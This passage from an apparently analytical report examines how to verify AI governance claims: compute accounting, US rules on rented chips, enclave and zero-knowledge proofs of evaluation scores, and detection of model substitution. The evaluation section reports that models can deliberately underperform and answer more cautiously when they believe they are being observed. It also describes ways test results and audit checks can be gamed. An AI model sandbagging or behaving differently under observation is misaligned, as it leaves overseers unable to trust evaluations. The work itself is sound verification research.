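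Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, with an explanation of the method, an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. The report could at first be part of the framework that large developers must publish under California's SB 53. Dean and Larsen would move it into financial disclosures as soon as possible, or have a regulator require it with serious penalties. They expect this to make executives check the figures carefully, though executives could still lie and staff could mislead them.

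### An error of 6%

Dean and Larsen judge their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. The figure is their own estimate, and a trial audit might give a very different one.

If the error means 6% of all compute, it would be acceptable for their purpose, because an auditor could still easily distinguish a company that spends 66% of its compute on improving capabilities from one that spends 20%. But 6% may be too much for ruling out a hidden training run. In Marlow's fleet of 100,000 chips, it would leave room for a hidden run of about 1.9×10^25 FLOP over 90 days, nearly twice the EU threshold.

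The same percentage error also leaves more compute unaccounted for in a larger fleet. ChinaTalk puts Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Six percent of that is 72,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 2.2×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the American threshold. A regulator that wants to rule out runs of a fixed size would therefore have to demand greater accuracy from larger companies. It could also require evidence about every large block of connected chips, whatever the overall error.

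### What counts as capabilities research

Much of the 6% probably depends on how an auditor classifies research. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it improves what models can do at all, even if it also makes them safer. This clearly covers training more capable models, experiments on algorithms, and generating or filtering training data. They concede that they have no precise definition for the many less clear cases.

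Suppose Marlow's safety team builds a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning. The tool helps catch a misbehaving model, but another team could use it to choose better training examples. Or suppose an engineer asks Marlow's own model to write some code. If the code is for the payroll system, the request has nothing to do with capabilities, but if it speeds up training, it belongs in the 64%. The chips do almost the same work either way. The proposed log is meant to deal with this by linking each request to any research jobs it leads to.

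Counting all work with mixed effects as capabilities research avoids the relabelling problem that safety exemptions create. But under a strict limit on capabilities compute, a company might cut its most useful safety research first, because that research often also helps capabilities. Dean and Larsen think the exact boundary matters little as long as nothing outside it has a large effect on capabilities. That seems right for a slowdown, where a few misclassified projects make little difference, but a company close to its limit would argue over how each project was classified.

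Their plan also lets outsiders check some of the sorting. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random, with probability proportional to the compute they used. If a tenth of that category's compute were misclassified, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project (1 − 0.9^30). If only a hundredth were, the chance would be 26%. Readers would still have to recognise the mistake from a short description written by the company.

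### American rules on exported and rented chips

No government yet requires disclosures of this kind, but American export controls make companies keep some of the records that compute accounting needs. The controls are meant to keep advanced chips from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export these chips to a company headquartered in China, even if it is located elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restates this rule in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

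It was less clear whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS reversed this position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule it filed on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

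Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know it will give companies based in the embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed for Marlow's chips, a cluster of that size would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

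Under the rule, a supplier has "knowledge" of who will use the chips if it has reason to know. It must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the government presumes that the supplier knew, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A similar presumption would be useful to any verifier, because a refusal to answer would count against the company that refuses. The supplier must also keep the records, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

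The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres that work as a single pool. It also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received its chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence. Shipments to companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them, which in effect starts a small registry.

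The rule exempts compute that a customer uses only for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or posts to users. BIS therefore has to find out whether customers are using chips to recommend videos or to train a language model, which is a version of the classification problem. ChinaTalk sees the exemption as one of the main ways the rule could fall short. It also notes that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, though it expects BIS to clarify this.

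Enforcement is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, so a company might challenge the rule in court. If the rule stands, breaking it could bring a civil fine of up to about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq (2026), and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison in criminal cases.

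Congress may soon add location checks. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventories. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports, citing unnamed sources, that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

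The version that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It leaves the mechanism open, so regular on-site inspections might be enough without any signal from the chip. But inspectors who announce their visits learn mainly what the owner wants them to see, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections can be.

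### Objections to monitoring

A government with a registry of most AI chips and their renters could use it to find an undeclared training run, or to put pressure on a laboratory or newspaper it disliked. Dean and Larsen's logs would also contain many customers' conversations. Companies already hold much of this data, but an audit would give more people a reason to look at it, and an agency that obtained it for one purpose might later use it for another.

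Several features of the proposals reduce the danger. The published disclosures would contain mostly percentages and short project descriptions, and private auditors would check the logs. Thresholds can exclude ordinary users. The rule on rented compute does this with a threshold of 760 H100s, since few universities or newspapers use that many. These safeguards seem good enough for bills and chip counts, which contain no private conversations, but less so for transcripts. An auditor may need to read some transcripts to check that customer traffic really comes from customers. A law could limit auditors to a small sample and forbid them to share what they read, but customers would have to trust later governments to keep those restrictions.

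In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the Chip Security Act's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Two weeks later, however, it announced that it would require overseas neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, a requirement that makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

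The commercial objection is harder to answer. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the chip bills would drive foreign customers to other suppliers. He compares them with 1998 rules that put American satellites under the same export controls as missiles, after which foreign manufacturers marketed satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. American controls already limit the competition in China, so those sales are weak evidence of whether a buyer in Brazil would reject a chip because of a location check. But if many buyers did, a registry based on American sales would cover a shrinking share of the world's chips.

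China's government has objected on security grounds. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, citing American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A tool that only reports a chip's location is much less threatening than one that can switch the chip off, and outside experts can inspect an open-source program to check whether it can do so. But the program sends its data to an American company, so China would have to trust that company as well as the code.

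A treaty would need an arrangement both governments could accept, perhaps with jointly inspected devices and a shared registry. It would also have to cover Huawei's chips, which do not appear in any American company's sales records.

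## Proving an evaluation result

A regulator with a complete account of Marlow's chips would still not know whether Marlow's model could help someone make a biological weapon. Somebody has to test the model to find out, and other people need a reason to believe the score. The claim to prove is that a specific model got a specific score on a specific test under specific settings.

The settings, which are easy to overlook, include the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts, the tools the model can use and whether its safeguards are on. They also include the test harness, which is the software that gives the model its tasks, records its answers and, in long tasks, controls what it can look back on. Suppose an auditor gives Marlow's model a set of puzzles. The model scores 60% with the standard harness that the auditor uses for every company, and 95% with one that Marlow designed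 to help the model manage its working memory. Both scores are genuine, but if a law allowed only models that scored below 80%, Marlow's would pass only with the standard harness.

Less conspicuous choices about how a model is tested also affect its score. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It scored 51.4% with compressed weights and 58.9% with uncompressed weights and a different context size (the amount of text the model can take in at once). For comparison, they cite a published score of 66.7%, obtained with five worked examples in the prompt.

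A useful certificate therefore has to tie the score to everything that produced it:

A = Sign(measurement ‖ H(model) ‖ H(test code) ‖ H(questions) ‖ score)

H is a hash function, and the measurement is a fingerprint of the software that ran the test. The test code should include the harness and the other settings, so that changing one of them, such as by allowing a second attempt at each question, would change the fingerprint.

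### How a chip signs a statement

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, can produce such a certificate. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the general mechanism, which has four steps:

1. When the machine starts, a small program fixed in the chip takes a fingerprint of the next program before handing over to it. That program does the same for the one after it, up to the operating system and the test software. The chip adds each fingerprint to a running record: new record = H(old record ‖ H(next program)). The final record is the measurement, and changing any program, or the order in which they start, changes it.
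2. The manufacturer has built a secret key into the chip, which software cannot read out. The chip uses it to vouch for a second key, which signs reports.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurement and any result that the software wants to report, such as a test score.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key back to the manufacturer. It then compares the measurement with the value it expects for the approved software.

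Without the manufacturer's certificate, the verifier would know only that some key had signed the report. The verifier also has to check the version of the chip's built-in software, because a report from a version with a known security flaw can't be trusted.

The processor also encrypts the enclave's memory, so the machine's owner cannot read it. This makes it possible to test a secret model with secret questions.

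### A test that neither side can see

Marlow doesn't want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to give Marlow the questions, because Marlow could train the model on them. In the protocol that Schnabl and colleagues designed, both sides send their secrets to an enclave instead:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The enclave starts from publicly available software, creates a new pair of keys, and publishes an attestation that contains the public key. Anyone can encrypt data with this key, but only that enclave can decrypt it.
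3. Marlow checks the attestation, encrypts its weights and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the signing software.
5. The enclave releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties it to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

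Releasing only one result limits how much of the model a dishonest auditor's code could leak. Because the auditor must supply the questions for every test, Marlow can't repeat the test in private until the model passes by chance. Suppose a dangerous model's answers vary, giving it a 20% chance of passing any one run. With ten private runs, Marlow would have an 89% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8^10), and the certificate for the passing run would be genuine.

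Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without an AI chip. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared the results with those from the same processors without an enclave and from an Nvidia graphics chip.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
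| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the graphics chip, according to Schnabl and colleagues' own table. The 21.7-fold figure they give is for the ordinary processor without the enclave. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining gap comes from the lack of an AI chip. If a model had to write 10 million tokens during a test, the enclave would take 63 days and cost $580, while the graphics chip would take 14 hours and cost $12. The cost is trivial for a large developer, but the delay could postpone a release.

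An enclave with a suitable graphics chip is expected to reduce the overhead to about five times. Nvidia's H100 already has its own attestation system and can exchange encrypted data with an enclave on the main processor. But the leading models are too large for one chip, so the attestation has to cover many chips and the connections between them. Gloria Z describes enclave support as less mature on graphics chips than on ordinary processors.

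The prototype also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. For such cases, Schnabl and colleagues add a step in which an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the compressed model came from the full one. Marlow could then offer customers the full model and cite the test of the compressed one as a valid approximation. This seems too generous, because the signature proves where the compressed model came from, but not that both versions would get the same score. On a test where a high score means danger, a compressed model that scores 51% could pass when the full one, at 59%, would fail.

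### Several parties and open-ended questions

In an audit, one company might own the model, another the test questions and a third the software that marks the answers. *Cove*, a framework from 2026, provides reusable building blocks for such cases, so that the parties don't need a new protocol for each audit. Each block is an attested computation, and designers can chain several together, with different parties at different stages. The paper describes three uses: a private test, a service that shows its customers evidence of what its model can do, and "bilateral capability verification" between two parties. Cove's developers have run the private test from start to finish on Intel's enclave technology and published the code.

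A regulator might ask questions that have no answer key, such as whether Marlow trained its model on customers' medical records or whether its staff ignored a warning about a test. An "auditor in a box" is a language model that runs inside an enclave, where it reads a company's private files and answers questions about them. Both sides first sign a plan that specifies what the model may read, what it should look for and what it may release, which can be as little as a yes or no. If the model wrongly reports a violation, the company can send further evidence into the enclave and have the question asked again.

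*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement and calls it a move from attested execution to "attested reasoning". Rowstron argues that zero-knowledge proofs suit precise mathematical statements but not judgements about, for example, the logic of a company's code. Attested reasoning has the advantage of covering such judgements, but the reasoning is much less reliable than the execution. An attestation can prove that a particular language model output "no", but the answer may be wrong, especially if the files are incomplete or someone has written them to mislead the model.

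### Trusting the chip and its maker

All of these designs require trusting the company that makes the chip. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing keys could produce a valid report for any software without owning a chip. Only a few companies, such as AMD, Intel and Nvidia, hold these keys. A business customer may be content to trust them, but China's government would probably not accept an American developer's test result on the word of an American chipmaker.

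The machine also has to be physically secure. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop an attacker who can reach the hardware, but researchers with physical access to the machine have broken such protections. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a security vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which is not true of today's products. The test is therefore more trustworthy in a cloud provider's locked data centre, which keeps Marlow's staff away from the chip, than in Marlow's own building.

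Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. If each of three enclaves had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, someone trying to forge matching results on all three would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of succeeding. However, the weights and questions would also be in three places, and the chance that at least one enclave leaked them would rise from 5% to 14%. Marlow may therefore prefer a single enclave, while the regulator would prefer three.

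Even a sound chip can sign a misleading report if its measurement leaves something out. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which stressed this problem. In a safety test, for example, if the chip doesn't measure the options file that limits the length of the model's answers, a tester could shorten the answers without changing the certificate. Outsiders also need the source code and a way to rebuild exactly the same program from it, because otherwise the measurement only identifies a program that nobody outside has examined.

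Gloria Z considers the difficulty of inspecting hardware the biggest obstacle to using enclaves in AI governance. Engineers have started to publish open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan, but outsiders still can't see much of how factories make the chips.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't rely on the chipmaker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to test scores. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights and runs the model on each test question. It then proves that a model with that fingerprint produced each answer. If the questions are x₁ to x_N, the correct answers y₁ to y_N and the model's answers f(x₁) to f(x_N), anyone can calculate:

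accuracy = (number of questions with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) ÷ N

Publishing every answer would give competitors material for training an imitation of the model. South and colleagues therefore suggest a further proof that checks all the others and reveals only the accuracy. This would take more computation, and someone would have to audit the code that calculates the accuracy.

With this method, unlike with an enclave, Marlow sees the questions, because it has to run the model itself. The auditor could reveal them only after Marlow had published the fingerprint, when it would be too late to train that model on them. But the auditor would then need new questions for Marlow's next model.

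South and colleagues could prove results only for small models. For a program that recognises handwritten digits, the proofs for a whole test set took up less than 100 megabytes. They also tried a small language model resembling GPT-2, which needed a separate proof for each token it generated. *NanoZK* (2026) found that ezkl, the toolkit South and colleagues used, ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine while handling small parts of a language model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) reported the first proof of this type for an image-recognition model of a practical size.

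Progress since then has been fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it had tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve runs at about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a system for models with about 30 billion parameters.

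| System | Parameters of the model | One proof covers | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (17 billion active) | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average | 19 MB | 17 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

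An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model as FlashProve, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Sable needs 41 to 50 times as much, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and an outsider could work out the weights from about 20,000 of them. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

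FlashProve would need about 78 minutes on one H100 to prove the result of a multiple-choice exam of 500 questions, each filling 1,024 tokens. The proofs would fill 9.4 gigabytes and take an auditor about 2.4 hours to check. By default, each proof covers only one token of the reply, which is enough when the answer is a single letter. FlashProve is much less suitable for a test in which the model works on a problem for hours, because it can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at a time.

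Like most proofs of training, these proofs cover a slightly different model, converted to whole-number arithmetic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that companies don't run this converted model. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the first choice of FlashProve's converted model at every token. This is a serious problem for proving where a particular reply came from, but it matters less for a test score, which is an average over many answers. Solberg found that the converted versions of two models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. A regulator could allow for a difference of that size, but nobody has shown that it would be as small on a test of dangerous skills.

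### A genuine result from a poor test

Suppose the cryptography and hardware are perfect, and Marlow's certificate shows that its model scored 22% on the biological-weapons test, below the limit of 30%. The regulator can be sure of the score, but the model could still be unsafe.

The test may not measure the danger. If it consists of exam questions about viruses, a model could do badly on it and still be good at helping someone fix a failed experiment. A model could also answer every question correctly but offer nothing beyond what is in a textbook. Someone has to compare the test with what a real attacker would need.

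A low score is also weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because the testers may have failed to elicit it. In the puzzle example, Marlow could have received a valid certificate for 60% even though the same model scored 95% with another harness. But the certificate ties the score to specific test settings. If the test code is public or open to inspection under an agreement, a critic can point out that the model had one attempt and no tools, and ask for a better test.

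Seeing the questions in advance usually makes a model look better than it is. In a danger test, however, Marlow wants a low score, so it might be tempted to train the model to refuse those particular questions. The enclave helps most here because it keeps the auditor's questions secret. It can't help with a public test such as MMLU, whose questions have been on the internet for years.

The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported an experiment in which it gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously when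 they believed they were talking to employees of an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models no longer do this, so the behaviour is harder to spot.

An enclave hides the questions from the developer but not from the model, which could recognise a test from its style. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is sceptical of reviewing random conversations, because this doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, because sampling could show that a test score was misleading, but only for abilities that people already use.

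### What a human auditor can judge

Someone inside the company can investigate some of these doubts by asking why the team chose this test, whether it tried others first, and what worries the engineers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo thinks access to staff matters more than access to files. Krywko quotes him as saying that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

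Human judgement has weaknesses apart from who pays the auditor. Chiodo warns that evaluators who work in the same office as the staff and join them for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them. An audit team also needs someone who understands each role in the development team, and such people are scarce. There is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions and neither could prove the other wrong.

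A signed test result covers much less than an audit, but it doesn't depend on the auditor's character. It could also make a bad finding harder to hide. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. If the evaluators ran their tests in an enclave that sent every result straight to a public log, the company could still redact their explanation of a bad score, but the score itself would be public.

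## Checking that the model in use is the model that was tested

Marlow's test result is of little use to customers unless the model answering them is the one that was tested. After the test, Marlow could switch to a cheaper model under the same name, a practice researchers call model substitution. Customers see only the model's name and the text they get back. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which examines companies that host other developers' models, describes the model names those companies use as claims, not attestations.

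A model can also change by mistake without the developer noticing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing its most likely next words, and some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### What counts as the same model

"The same model" could mean the same weights file, with exactly matching fingerprints. It could mean the same behaviour, so that two services are equally likely to give any particular answer. Or it could mean that the whole system is the same, including the weights, their precision, the provider's hidden instructions, the safeguards and any software that chooses between models.

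Researchers define "the same model" differently. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines identity by a model's family and size, so a compressed copy is still the same model. Song proposes that providers commit to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and rule for choosing words, so adding one hidden instruction would make it a different model.

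The definitions give different answers in four hard cases:

| Case | Same weights file? | Same behaviour? | Same whole system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compressed copy | No | Nearly, on many tasks | No |
| A changed system prompt | Yes | Often not | No |
| A router that sends some questions to a cheaper model | For some answers | For some answers | Only if the tester included the router |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Presumably | Except where the safeguards act | No |

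A compressed copy of a model has a new fingerprint, which doesn't show how close the copy is to the original. It may not show where the copy came from either, because compressing the same file on different machines can give different results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) recommends that publishers record the computing environment and use a repeatable compression method. Others could then compress the original themselves and check that the files match, which would prove where the copy came from but not that it is safe.

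A system prompt is instructions that the provider adds to the start of every conversation, and customers usually can't see them. If Marlow deleted the line "do not help with dangerous pathogens", the weights would still match the test certificate.

When a router chooses between models, the test results depend on whether the tester tested one model or the whole system. Suppose Marlow's large model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and its small one refuses 90%. If Marlow tested only the large model and then sent a fifth of all requests to the small one, the share of dangerous requests answered would rise from 1% to 2.8%. A test of the whole system would measure the 2.8%, but might not show that most of the failures came from the small model.

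Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. That is accurate if "model" means the weights file, but the two could give very different replies to a question about a weapon, and they might be impossible to tell apart on ordinary questions.

A regulator needs to define the model as the whole system, because a test with safeguards on is valid only for a system that has those safeguards. It should also record the fingerprint of the weights, to identify products that share the same underlying abilities. Those products could share a test of what the model can do with its safeguards off, but each would need its own test of the safeguards. Repeating the tests after every edit to a prompt would be unworkable, so the regulator would have to list the changes that require a new test. The list should probably include at least new weights, lower precision, weaker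 safeguards and a new router.

Most customers need the same behaviour on their own tasks. A translation firm has little reason to object to a compressed copy that translates equally well, except that it may be paying full price for a cheaper product. But scientists who publish results about a named model need something closer to the regulator's definition, or others can't repeat their work.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

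In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and entered a different version on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed this was the model they could download, but the released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style voters had seen.

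LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the entry consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its rules and added the released version, which ranked below months-old rivals, according to Neowin.

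Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised entries and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But readers could not tell from the leaderboard that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

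Requiring every score to include a fingerprint of the tested weights would probably have exposed the mismatch on the first day, since anyone could have checked the fingerprint against the released file. The public could also compare the two versions' answers because Meta had released one of them. If Marlow did the same with a closed model, outsiders would have nothing to compare.

### Comparing answers with a reference

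A statistical test can compare a service's answers with those from a copy of the model that the tester trusts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even two identical copies rarely give the same long answer. The tester therefore has to compare many answers to check whether both sets could have come from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked models to continue short passages from Wikipedia, and measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they had the same character. They then calculated:

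distance = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one of each)

Suppose these averages are 120, 150 and 115 matching characters. The distance is 120 + 150 − (2 × 115) = 40. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be almost equal and the distance close to zero. To see whether a distance of 40 could have arisen by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least 40 apart.

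In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as compression with a median success rate of 77.4%, while wrongly flagging 5% of unchanged models. It was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision to 16 bits. It could also detect fine-tuning on a thousand examples, even when they were unrelated to the test prompts.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. At least one differed about as much as a completely different model would have. Together.ai passed every test although it had disclosed that it compressed models, so its compression was either very mild or missed by the test. (Liang co-founded Together.ai, but the researchers did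 not share the work with the company before publishing it.)

Two tests from 2026 use much shorter answers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often gave 47 and Llama 3.3 most often gave 53. Bruckner put ten such questions, on topics such as colours, animals and cities, to 165 models in four languages. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

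*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests resellers with five questions that each have a fixed set of options. The tester asks each question 50 times and compares how often each option comes up with 1,000 stored replies per question from the official service. Collecting the stored replies costs up to about $1 per model, and the tester can reuse them in later audits.

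| Test | Requests per audit | Accuracy | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200 to 250 | Median of 77.4% of changes detected, with 5% false alarms | Under $1 |
| Bruckner | 120 | 10.6% errors of each kind | At most a few cents |
| Bruckner | 240 | 9.5% errors of each kind | At most a few cents |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Over 99.5% correct for four models studied closely | $0.003 to $0.048 |

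Bruckner's figures are equal error rates, meaning the test wrongly rejects honest services as often as it wrongly accepts substitutes. The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because Gao and colleagues' figure includes compressed and watermarked copies, whereas the newer tests involved telling one model from another, which is easier. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found output-based checks unreliable when a provider compresses the model or replaces it for only some requests.

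A low error rate can still produce many false accusations. With all 40 combinations of question and language, Bruckner's equal error rate falls to 7.3%. If a regulator used this test on 1,000 services, 50 of which serve a substitute, it would catch about 46 of the substitutes but also flag about 69 honest services, so 60% of the flagged services would be honest. The regulator could set a stricter limit for flagging and miss more substitutes, or treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

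Honest providers' versions of the same model can also differ a lot. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and ten pairs differed more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. GPT-4 from Microsoft's cloud differed from GPT-4 from OpenAI nearly as much as two different models typically do. Bruckner mentions updated weights, permitted compression and caching as innocent explanations.

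Miao and colleagues found that changing only the system prompt or sampling settings could get an unchanged model flagged. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises existing tests for comparing a service with only one configuration of the claimed model, so that an honest provider's update looks like substitution. To avoid this, providers could announce each change and let testers collect new reference answers, which would be cheap at these prices.

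Statistical tests can also estimate how often a router uses a cheaper model. Suppose the advertised model answers "7" to one question 80% of the time and the cheaper one 20% of the time. If a quarter of requests go to the cheaper model, "7" should appear in 65% of replies, or about 32 times out of 50 instead of 40. If only a twentieth do, it should appear about 38 times, and a shortfall that small could easily be chance. Miao and colleagues combine all five questions to estimate the share, and suggest using this to check a provider that says it uses a fallback model only when it is overloaded. The estimate assumes that the router treats all questions alike. Many routers send easy questions to the cheaper model, and picking a number is easy, so the estimate may overstate how often ordinary requests go there.

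### Where the reference comes from

A tester can use the published weights as the reference for an open model such as Llama, and the developer's own service as the reference for a closed model sold through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used official services to audit unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the developers don't offer it. The paper identified 17 such resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, and tested 24 models offered by three of them. Eleven failed an identity check and three more deviated substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The paper stresses that such checks can support a claim of substitution but can't prove it, and that its results don't cover the other 14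 resellers. Some of the 187 research papers may nevertheless report results from a different model than the one they name.

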